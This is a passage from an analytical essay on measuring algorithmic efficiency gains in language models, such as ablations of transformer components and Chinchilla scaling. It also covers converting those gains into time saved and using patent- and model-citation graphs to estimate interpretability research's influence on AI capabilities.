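If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1, so the gain is the same at every scale. If α′ is larger, the gain grows with compute.

### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The estimate came from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models, led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The analysis relied on a statistical model of published results, so it estimated the total gain without identifying the innovations behind it.

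The ablations found mostly small gains. Rotary positional encodings cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original encodings. A newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) cut it by a factor of 1.17, and the choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference. Normalising a layer's input instead of its output reduced compute by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, a version of the Adam learning rule, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with the simple rule of moving every weight directly down the slope.

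The comparison also included the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads a text one token at a time while keeping a running memory, and was a standard architecture for language before 2017. Starting from an LSTM, all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. The paper then multiplies this by published estimates for three things that the team did not test: mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of a model's many sub-networks (about twofold); better datasets (about threefold); and better ways of cutting text into tokens (about 1.6-fold). The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

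The combined gain of 7.9 is also much less than 21.7, the product of the individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to a car. A Ford Model T's engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Similarly, when an ablation puts an old component in a newer model, the component does worse partly because it doesn't match the newer parts.

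Multiplying the gains from single changes overstates their combined effect, but it is uncertain by how much. When the team reverted four components of the modern transformer at once, the product of the single gains was 3.55 and the measured factor was 1.33. But the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs, and a footnote gives 2.7 for a direct comparison of individual runs, which is much closer to 3.55. The same change of method lowers the factor for the full comparison with the LSTM from 7.9 to 5.9. With either method, anyone who adds up a field's contribution from gains reported in separate papers will probably overestimate it.

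One remedy is to add the components in every possible order and average the logarithm of each one's gain. Suppose two components each give a 1.2-fold gain alone and a threefold gain together. Removing either one from the finished model reduces the gain by a factor of 2.5, while adding either one first gives only a 1.2-fold gain. Averaging the logarithms assigns each component a gain of √3, or about 1.7, and the two gains multiply to exactly three. The drawback is that every extra component doubles the number of combinations to train.

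Most of the missing factor of 290 seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The transformer with four components reverted had an exponent of 0.089, so those later refinements hardly changed how well the architecture scales.

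The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the budget of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes (rounded) | 3,360 | 100% |

Chinchilla rebalancing means dividing compute between model size and training text as DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, many minor innovations, or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

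### How far a small experiment can be trusted

The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters and used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, calls this "heroically extrapolating". Over that range, small errors in the slopes greatly change the result. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations at its measured value, would put the total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The curves fit the small models almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that the same trends continue at larger scales.

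Another weakness is that researchers spent years learning how to scale and tune transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs since they fell out of use. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap they measured. Other researchers found settings that nearly closed a similar gap between AdamW and the simple learning rule it replaced, which engineers had long considered inherently worse for transformers.

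Even so, the basic finding that some gains grow with scale seems fairly reliable, because the advantage already increases within the range of the experiments. In both versions of the test on the exponents, the transformer and Chinchilla together still accounted for more than half of the total gain, measured in logarithms.

A method's measured benefit can depend on how much compute is used to test it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts provides a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. A university group with a small compute budget would find a gain of only 10% and perhaps drop the method. Another method might do very well in the group's tests but be useless in a large model. A claim that an interpretability finding did or didn't help therefore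 needs to specify the compute budget it applies to.

Davidson also shows that a company can calculate its own gain in two reasonable ways. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the gain is about 3.3. The company could also use the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods could match this smaller model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the gain is 2.5. The larger figure is the right one for estimating how much later a model would have appeared without the new methods, since it applies to the model the company built. The smaller figure is better for predicting what new methods would achieve if compute stopped growing.

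The measured gain also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that are identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last. Every model in the series has the same twofold gain over an ordinary transformer, so this baseline correctly shows no algorithmic progress. But the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute. Using the LSTM as the baseline would therefore suggest rapid algorithmic progress even though the methods had not changed.

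### Dividing the credit

Gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and each gain's share of the total is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total gain. Chinchilla's share is ln 3.7 / ln 3,360 = 1.31 / 8.12, or 16%. The transformer's is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%.

Under the labelling rules in the previous section, the transformer is engineering and Chinchilla's formula for the loss is understanding. Understanding-oriented research then accounts for 16% of the reconstructed gain, plus whatever it contributed to the later components. An analyst who counts a fitted curve as engineering would get 0% plus that same contribution. The difference of 16 percentage points is larger than the gain from the later components and mixture of experts combined.

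The 16% is uncertain. If Chinchilla's gain stays at 3.7 while the total rises from 485 to 35,860, its share falls from 21% to 12%. The share also changes with the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for Chinchilla's gain gives almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. A gain of 1 means no improvement, so the finding greatly helped developers who trained with a lot of compute but didn't help those who trained with little.

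Chinchilla's effect is also harder to measure because it corrected an earlier scaling study. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. Chinchilla recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Later researchers attributed the earlier error to Kaplan's team using small models, not counting the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, and keeping the warm-up phase at the start of training the same length for every run.

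Kaplan's formula also counts as understanding-oriented research under the same labelling rules. If developers would have divided their compute well without any theory, then his study reduced their efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets and Chinchilla restored it, so the two papers together produced no net gain. If developers would otherwise have chosen an even worse split, for example one that wasted a factor of five, then Kaplan's study improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.35 and Chinchilla by a further factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues say that for many models it is unclear which rule the developers followed, if any, and that their calculation is not causal evidence. Kaplan's curves may also have persuaded companies that larger training runs were worthwhile. That would have increased the amount of compute they used, which a measure of efficiency doesn't include.

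Disagreement over credit for the transformer matters much more than disagreement over credit for Chinchilla, because the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla for 16%. If understanding-oriented research deserved a quarter of the credit for the transformer, its share of the total would rise by 18 percentage points. An ablation can't settle how much credit the research deserves, because it measures what a component does and doesn't show where the idea came from.

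### Converting gains into time

To estimate acceleration, analysts have to convert gains into time. Suppose that a finding makes training m times more efficient, and that methods in general improve by a factor of g each year. Without the finding, developers are behind by a factor of m. They catch up after t years, when g^t = m, so

t = ln(m) / ln(g)

The hard part is g. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it by first putting 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and fitted both to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. They then assumed that

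capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly factor is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

This figure is rough. The LLaMA 2 family gives fourfold a year, LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. The method also assumes that k is the same at every scale and for every generation of methods, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer changed the slope. Epoch AI's essay surveys the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

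The table converts two gains at several rates of progress. The smaller gain is typical of a useful refinement, and the larger is Chinchilla's.

| Yearly progress in methods | A 1.2-fold gain | A 3.7-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023) | 90 days | 1.76 years |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 37 days | 0.73 years |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI) | 29 days | 0.57 years |
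| 50-fold (upper end of both ranges) | 17 days | 0.33 years |

At sixfold a year, a 20% improvement saves about five weeks, and a discovery as large as Chinchilla saves almost nine months. These leads last only until someone else finds the same thing. A finding saves less time when the field is moving faster, because other improvements make up for its absence sooner.

The formula also holds compute fixed. If compute budgets are growing, developers who lack a finding can make up part of the loss by spending more on compute. When compute grows by a factor of h each year, the delay is ln(m) / ln(g × h). Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. With sixfold yearly progress in methods, that growth cuts the delay from 37 days to 21 for the smaller gain, and from 0.73 years to 0.41 for the larger one. The shorter figures are closer to what people usually mean by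 acceleration.

Some published rates of progress are unsuitable for this calculation. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a forum post, estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the compute needed to repeat an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Repeating a result is easier than reaching it first, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The post distinguishes this catching up from progress at the frontier, and only the rate of frontier progress shows how long the leading developers would take to replace a missing idea. The post's method is also unstable, as a commenter objected, giving a rate of about twofold a year for one level of capability and about 30,000-fold for another.

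*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that estimates that agree may measure different things. Three well-known figures imply that costs halve every six to eight months, but two are for training a model and one is for running it.

The pace may also have changed in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that a measure of the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A reply on LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its main training runs for two years, so when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a good deal of unused compute took effect almost at once. If so, the acceleration is a poor guide to g.

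*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain this. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. If progress in methods did double in speed, from sixfold to 36-fold a year, a 1.2-fold gain would now save about 19 days instead of 37.

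### What compute-equivalent gains leave out

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments exclude improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested these directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe and an openly published body of text, and trained models on combinations of the two. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave 3.7-fold. (The match with Chinchilla's figure is a coincidence.)

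On a log scale, about two thirds of that progress came from data. Much of the work was collecting more of the web and filtering it well, for example with a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model. This is engineering under almost any definition, so including it reduces the share of progress attributable to understanding-oriented research. As a rough illustration, multiplying the 3,360-fold total by 12 would lower Chinchilla's share from 16% to 12%. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn poor text along with good.

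They also argue that efficiency was probably not the main benefit of better training recipes. As training runs grow, gradients can explode or vanish and memory can run out, and many innovations mattered because they let engineers use more compute. An ablation on a small model that trains smoothly without the innovation will miss this benefit. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about normalisation, which gave modest savings in their tests but makes training much more reliable, and about FlashAttention, which computes attention using less time and energy but the same number of operations.

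The omission is particularly important for understanding-oriented research. For example, muP lets engineers reuse a small model's settings on a large one. In a small experiment where researchers have already found the best learning rate by trial and error, muP would show a gain close to 1. In a run that costs many millions of dollars, nobody can afford to try eight learning rates, so the fair comparison is with a model whose settings are partly guesswork, and the gain could be much larger. Interpretability could also help indirectly if it let engineers find out sooner why a run was failing. To capture such benefits, a study would have to count all the compute and working time a team spent on a project, including failed attempts.

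The largest omission is everything that happens after the main phase of training. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning at that stage, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss after the main phase, so loss alone would show almost no progress between them. But GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

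Models such as o3 also reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although these models cost considerably more to run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models. A complete account of the past few years would therefore give the transformer and Chinchilla a smaller share than they have in the reconstruction up to 2023. It would also need a unit that combines the costs of training and running a model, and researchers have not agreed on one.

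Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, but he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that an Anthropic researcher clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning.

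Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Most outside estimates of g, which the conversion to time depends on, rely on such figures. Outsiders who overestimate a model's compute underestimate how much its methods contributed to its performance. If that error has grown over the years, they have also underestimated how fast methods improve, and a single finding saves less time than the table shows.

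Developers could replace much of this guesswork by running their own full-scale ablations, but they have a commercial reason to keep the results private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

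## Measuring the citation distance from research to technology

Ablations don't show where the ideas behind a model's components came from. Economists often trace ideas through patents, which are public and dated and cite earlier patents and scientific papers. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) used these citations to count the steps between a piece of research and the nearest patented invention. The same method could work for AI, with released models in place of patented inventions, but it would need several changes.

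### The distance measure

Ahmadpoor and Jones combined about 4.8 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 and about 32 million scientific articles from 1945 to 2013 into one citation network (Kellogg Insight, *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*, 2017). Articles cite articles, patents cite patents, and some patents cite articles. The patents that cite articles, and the articles they cite, form the boundary between science and technology.

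A paper's distance, D, is the number of steps in the shortest chain of citations from any patent to that paper:

D(i) = 1, if a patent cites paper i

D(i) = 1 + the smallest D(j) among the papers j that cite paper i, otherwise

A patent's distance is the number of citations in the shortest chain from it to a paper. A patent that cites a paper has a distance of 1. A patent that cites no papers has a distance one greater than the smallest distance among the patents it cites. A paper or patent is unconnected if no citation chain links it to a document of the other kind.

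To calculate the distances, a computer first labels every paper that a patent cites with a 1. It then finds all the papers that those papers cite and gives a 2 to any that have no label yet. It repeats this with 3, 4 and so on until it finds no new papers. In a small invented graph, the result looks like this:

| Document | Citations | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Patent X | cites paper A | 1 |
| Patent Y | cites only patent X | 2 |
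| Paper A | patent X cites it | 1 |
| Paper B | paper A cites it | 2 |
| Paper C | papers A and B cite it | 2 |
| Paper D | paper C cites it | 3 |
| Paper E | only paper F cites it, and nothing cites F | unconnected |

Paper C has a three-step chain through B and A and a two-step chain through A alone, so its distance is 2. The distance does not depend on how much each document used the one it cites. It is the same whether A mentions C once in passing or copies C's method.

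### What Ahmadpoor and Jones found

Of the papers with at least one citation, 79.7% connected to a later patent, and 60.5% of patents connected to an earlier paper. The most common distance for connected papers was three steps. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2018) reports that patents directly cited only 1.41 million of the 32 million papers, or 4.4%. Most connected papers are therefore linked to patents only through other papers.

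Citation distance varies widely by field. Patents directly cited 42% of the connected papers in computer science, while connected mathematics papers were 4.97 steps away on average. AI papers are probably close to patents too, and so many would score 1 that the raw distance would be less useful for comparing them. Papers on deep-learning theory might be farther away, like those in mathematics. The computer science figure is an uncertain guide to AI because machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences and as preprints, while the 32 million documents were mainly journal articles.

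On average, 6.66 years passed between a paper and the application for a patent that cited it directly. Kellogg Insight reports that indirect links usually formed within 20 years, which Jones considers fairly quick. That is very slow for AI. The transformer paper came out in June 2017, and 6.66 years later, in early 2024, ChatGPT had already been out for more than a year.

Recent research looks less connected to technology than it will eventually be, because it has had less time to attract citations from patents. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) covers patent citations to every article that 244 prominent journals published between 1984 and 2016. Patents had cited 10.1% of all the articles, but nearly 16% of those from 2000. Interpretability is a young field, so comparing it with all of AI engineering would make it look further from technology than it is. An analyst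 can avoid this by comparing papers from the same year and counting only the links that formed within, say, two years of publication.

Papers at the boundary were 3.72 times as likely as others to be among the most highly cited in their field. Popular papers are easier for inventors and patent lawyers to find, however, so this doesn't establish that useful science is also good science. Among some 859,000 biomedical papers that patents had cited, Ke found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between citations from patents and citations from other papers. Counting a paper's academic citations is therefore a poor substitute for tracing its use.

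Patents at the boundary were also 52% more likely than others to become highly cited. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger 2024) uses the same distance to estimate a "science premium", the extra private value of patents that rely on science. Watzinger and Schnitzer, whose work Clancy describes in *How useful is science*, found that patents closer to science were more valuable. Many people in the technology sector nevertheless doubt that a science premium exists and credit applied engineering with the valuable inventions, much as sceptics of interpretability do.

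Part of this premium may come from how patent lawyers search the literature. Bryan and colleagues found that patents with more scientific references on the front page were more valuable by four measures, while references in the body of the patent had a weaker relationship with value or none. They suggest that applicants search more thoroughly when they expect a patent to be valuable. If so, a valuable patent can be at distance 1 because its lawyers searched carefully, even if its inventors never read the paper it cites.

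### What a patent citation is evidence of

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these links. One interpretation, as Ke explains, is that a citation marks a flow of knowledge, so the inventors benefited from the paper. The other is that it shows only that the paper and the invention cover related topics. The difference matters for AI because work on the same models looks closely related even if interpretability researchers and engineers have learned nothing from each other.

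Patent law partly supports the second interpretation. Anyone involved in a US application must disclose the documents they know of that could bear on whether the invention is new and non-obvious. The patent's front page lists these documents and any that the examiner adds. Bryan and colleagues point out that the duty covers relevant documents that applicants first learn of long after finishing the invention. It doesn't cover tools that helped to build the invention, basic facts that guided the work, or information that steered the inventors away from unpromising approaches. Understanding-oriented research would often help in these ways. For example, an engineer who dropped a bad idea after reading an interpretability paper would have no legal reason to cite the paper.

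Incentives also distort which references a patent cites. *Linking Science and Industry* (Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González, 2025) says that applicants try to cite as little as possible, because each citation may limit what they can claim, whereas scientists cite broadly to show what their work rests on. But applicants in the United States who hide a relevant document risk losing the ability to enforce the patent, and some submit hundreds of references. Applicants in Europe have no such duty to disclose, and European patents tend to have shorter reference lists. A paper's distance can therefore depend on where the inventors applied for the patent.

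Patent examiners have little effect on the measured distance from a paper to the nearest patent. They add nearly half of the front-page citations to other patents, but only about 5% of those to academic articles. The chain from a paper to the nearest patent also includes only one citation by a patent, and the rest are between papers. Examiners matter more for the distances of patents, whose longer chains run through other patents. The open dataset *Reliance on Science in Patenting* marks whether an applicant or an examiner supplied each citation, so an analyst can exclude the examiners' citations and see whether the result changes.

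Citations in the body of a patent are a better guide to flows of knowledge than those on its front page. The body has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and inventors often write much of it themselves. Someone patenting a cancer drug, for example, might cite a paper there for the technique they used to give mice the disease. Bryan and colleagues found little overlap between the two sets of citations. Only 24% of the articles cited on the front page were also cited in the text, and only 31% of those cited in the text were also cited on the front page.

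They also tested whether citations in a patent's text or those on its front page better reflect what inventors know. For biotechnology patents that came from the same research as an academic paper, they used the paper's bibliography as a record of the inventors' knowledge. Works in that bibliography appeared 68% to 138% more often in the patent's text than on its front page. This is good evidence that citations in the text reflect that knowledge better, although people who write a paper and a patent together may copy references from one to the other.

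Marx and Fuegi (2020), in *Reliance on Science by Inventors*, extracted nearly 16 million citations from the text of US and European patents. Their software found 87.6% of the citations in a test set, with 99.4% accuracy. They also repeated two published studies that had used only front-page citations, and showed that leaving out citations in the text understated the relationship between science and invention.

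Ahmadpoor and Jones used front-page citations, so their graph has both missing links and spurious ones. The missing links make some papers' distances too long, and the spurious links make others too short. Correcting these errors would require checking individual citations.

Another check is to compare citations with firms' own accounts of the research they used. In 2013, Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen matched patents to a survey in which managers of industrial laboratories reported how much they relied on public research. Citations to universities' patents correlated poorly with the managers' answers, while citations to papers and other non-patent documents correlated better. Both kinds tended to miss what firms had learned through private contacts and contracts, or had used in their own basic research. Bryan and colleagues found that citations in the text of patents also correlate with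 the managers' answers. Managers may not know where an engineer got an idea, but they and patent lawyers have little reason to make the same mistakes, so their agreement suggests that some knowledge passed from the cited research to the inventions.

### Links based on text

Some researchers look for links in the wording of documents, which could in principle reveal influences that nobody cited. Gong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation from Academic Research*, assembled about 3.5 million AI papers and 2.36 million AI patents from 1960 to 2020. They turned each text into a vector and matched every paper with the patent whose vector was most similar.

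Every paper has a most similar patent, even if the two have little in common, so pairing them isn't evidence of influence. An analyst would have to set a minimum similarity and check by hand what the pairs above it have in common. Similarity also has no direction, so the patent may be older than the paper, whereas a citation points to earlier work.

The Translation Readiness Index of McCarthy and colleagues, the classifier trained on papers with and without patents, also relies on wording. Universities with higher average scores collaborate more with industry, but the correlation is 0.364, so the score accounts for about 13% of the variation. The index can identify work that sounds like an invention, but most understanding-oriented research doesn't, even when it helps somebody invent something. The index would therefore miss the cases in dispute.

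Language models can also directly estimate a paper's likely influence on technology. Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, tested this on 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015. Three models used each paper's title, abstract and details such as its authors and funding to score its likely impact. The scores were associated with the number of patents that later cited the paper, and the models identified high-impact papers better than chance. Their accuracy varied considerably between fields, journals and countries.

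Some of this success may come from hindsight, because the models learned from text written long after 2015, which may have included information about which papers became famous. Tao and colleagues describe their test as retrospective and don't claim that it shows an ability to forecast. To test forecasting, researchers would have to score new papers and wait, or use a model whose training data ends before the papers came out. For measuring acceleration, such scores are probably most useful for deciding which papers human readers should examine first.

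### An AI version of the graph

Patents miss much of the AI technology that spreads as open-source software. Even in medicine, where patents matter a lot, AI papers rarely cite them. Li and Bu (2026), in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, searched 189,073 AI-related articles in a biomedical archive and found that only 746, or about 0.4%, had a reference marked as a patent. This figure covers citations from papers to patents, the reverse of the direction Ahmadpoor and Jones traced, but it gives little reason to think that AI researchers look for new methods in patents.

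An AI version of the graph can replace patents with released models. Each model would be one node, made up of its technical report, published code and configuration files. A link from a model to a paper means that the model's report cites the paper or that its code implements the paper's method. A link between two models means that developers built one from the other, for example by training it further. To connect the graph to capabilities, an analyst should decide beforehand which models count, such as those that set a record on a broad index when they came out. Otherwise, almost any paper will be close to some model, however weak.

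Code is useful evidence because engineers often use a method without citing its source. If a settings file scales the learning rate with network width as muP prescribes, the developers probably used muP, even if their report doesn't mention it. The research side needs additional sources too, because much interpretability work appears only as forum posts or on company websites, and standard citation databases omit most of it. An analyst who relied on those databases would conclude that a large part of the field had no influence.

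The nodes on the research side should be the individual contributions from the labelling protocol. A report that cites the Chinchilla paper may use its formula or compare scores with its model, and the two uses look the same in a graph of whole papers.

Citations also differ in purpose. Li and Bu offer a way to record a citation's purpose, though they applied it to papers that cite patents. They had three language models read the sentences around each of 1,544 citations and choose among purposes such as giving background, adopting a method, comparing results, extending earlier work and criticising it. A purpose counted if at least two models chose it. Background citations were mostly neutral in tone and appeared in introductions, while citations that reported adopting something were more common in methods sections. One would expect this pattern if the labels were meaningful. But the models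 can make the same mistake, so people should check a random sample of the labels.

An analyst can turn these labels into weights by estimating the probability w that a citation of each type reflects real use. The strength of a chain of citations is the product of its weights, and its length is the sum of −ln w over its steps, so the shortest chain is also the strongest.

Suppose a technical report cites an interpretability paper as background, with w = 0.1. The report also adopts a method from a second paper, which adopted something from the interpretability paper, and each step has w = 0.8. The direct link has a strength of 0.1 and a length of 2.30. The two-step chain has a strength of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a length of 0.45. Plain citation distance would be 1 because of the direct link, although the two-step chain is much better evidence.

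The weights should be based on evidence. Researchers could draw a few hundred citations at random, ask the people who wrote them whether the cited work changed what they did, and use the share who say yes as the weight for each type of citation. Multiplying the weights still assumes that whatever passed along the first step also passed along the second. The second paper might have taken a dataset from the interpretability paper, while the model's developers took only the second paper's training method. Someone has to read a sample of the strongest chains from end to end to find out how often this happens.

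### Comparison with a random graph

In a network as dense as AI research, nearly everything connects to everything else. Suppose that ten later papers cite each paper, and that leading models directly cite one paper in a hundred, chosen at random. A paper lies within three steps of a model if a model cites the paper itself, one of the 10 papers that cite it, or one of the 100 papers that cite those. That gives 111 chances, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

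1 − 0.99¹¹¹ ≈ 67%

Within four steps there are 1,111 chances, and the probability is above 99.99%. Real papers share citing papers, so the true numbers would be lower. In this example, almost every paper still "leads to" a frontier model, even though the links carry no information. The 79.7% that Ahmadpoor and Jones found is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The remedy is to compare the real graph with randomly rewired versions. A computer picks two citations to documents published in the same year, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A cites D and C cites B. After millions of swaps, every document still has as many references and citations as before, and no document cites a later one, but which documents cite which is otherwise random. The analyst then recalculates the distances and repeats the procedure perhaps a thousand times.

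Suppose 70% of understanding-oriented contributions in the real graph are within three steps of a leading model. If the share in the rewired graphs is between 66% and 74%, the contributions' closeness reflects only their age and popularity. If it is between 50% and 55%, the contributions are closer to the models than age and popularity can explain.

The swapping rules determine what the comparison can detect. The computer must be able to swap understanding contributions with engineering ones. If it only swaps understanding contributions with each other, the number of direct citations from models to understanding research can't change, so the rewired graphs reproduce part of the result the analyst wanted to test.

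A difference from the random graphs also doesn't prove that knowledge flowed, because rewiring removes the tendency of papers to cite work on the same subject. A paper that explains attention would be close to models that use attention simply because they share a subject. It therefore helps to match each understanding contribution with an engineering contribution from the same year, on the same component and with a similar number of citations, and compare how close each is to the leading models.

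Even when links look real, counting them doesn't measure the size of each improvement. A component that cuts compute by 2% and one that cuts it by a factor of 3.7 each add one link to the graph. An analyst can multiply the strength of each chain by the logarithm of the component's compute-equivalent gain, so that a field with a few important links isn't ranked below one with many trivial ones.

### Unpublished work inside companies

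The largest gap in any such graph is the work that AI companies don't publish. In the patents Ahmadpoor and Jones studied, the research and the inventions mostly came from different organizations. Kellogg Insight reports that researchers at universities and nonprofits wrote nearly 80% of the papers that patents cited directly, while most of the patents citing them came from firms. In AI, the firms that build the strongest models also do a lot of the research. Patent applicants have a duty of disclosure, but companies writing technical reports don't, so a company can describe a model's test results at length and leave out how it trained the model.

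Company secrecy mainly makes understanding-oriented research look less influential than it is. If a company adopts a method that grew out of public interpretability work and keeps this secret, the citation graph is missing a real link. If its own staff discover a regularity in training and secretly use it to build the next model, the graph is missing both the research and the link. Sometimes the company reveals the final method but not the internal experiments that connect it to a public finding, so the finding looks more distant from the method than it is, or unrelated to it. A short, well-checked citation chain is therefore evidence for the existence claim, but the absence of a chain to a closed model is very weak evidence against influence.

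The bias in the share claim can go either way, because companies also hide engineering. Take a model with 20 important methods, of which 4 drew on understanding-oriented research, a true share of 20%:

| Methods disclosed | Visible links to understanding research | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of the 4, and 8 of the other 16 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 of the 4, and 5 of the other 16 | 3 | 38% |
| 1 of the 4, and 9 of the other 16 | 1 | 10% |

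The number of links is too low in every row, but the share is right, too high or too low depending on what the company chose to hide. There is no strong reason to expect the share to be wrong in one particular direction, even though the second row might seem the most realistic because companies publish interpretability research to show that they take safety seriously. The table counts methods that made the model better, and a competitor could use those whatever research they came from, so a company would have the same reason to hide them all.

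Citations in technical reports can also make interpretability look more influential than it is. A developer may cite many interpretability papers in a chapter on safety tests and say nothing about where its training methods came from. A graph that counted every citation would place these papers one step from a leading model. Labelling citations by function solves this if the labels separate uses that improve performance from uses that only check the finished model.

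Secrecy also produces citations that look causal but aren't. Suppose a company discovers something internally, an academic group publishes the same finding a year later, and the company cites that paper because it can't cite its own private notes. The paper appears to have helped, although the company would have built the same model without it, so the delay d for that company is zero. A citation graph contains no information about d, and only dated internal documents could show that the paper made no difference.

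Developers of fully open models release their training code, data and logs along with a report, which allows a rough check on how much the reports leave out. An analyst could build the graph from the reports alone, then add the other material and count the new links. If the reports contained only 30 of 50 links, the analyst would multiply link counts from other reports by about 1.7. That correction would probably be too small for closed companies, which disclose less.

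A better estimate would require an evaluator with access to a closed company's records, as METR had to some of Anthropic's. The evaluator could randomly sample the methods used in a recent model and trace each one through internal documents and interviews. It could then publish only how many drew on research that aims to understand AI, counting public and private research separately, so the company would not have to reveal any of the methods.

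## What citations and a survey show about interpretability's influence

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of the question so far. It used a citation graph, a survey and a hand-coded sample of papers to measure how interpretability affects the rest of natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling language. Both sides of the dispute can find support in its results.

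### How the study worked

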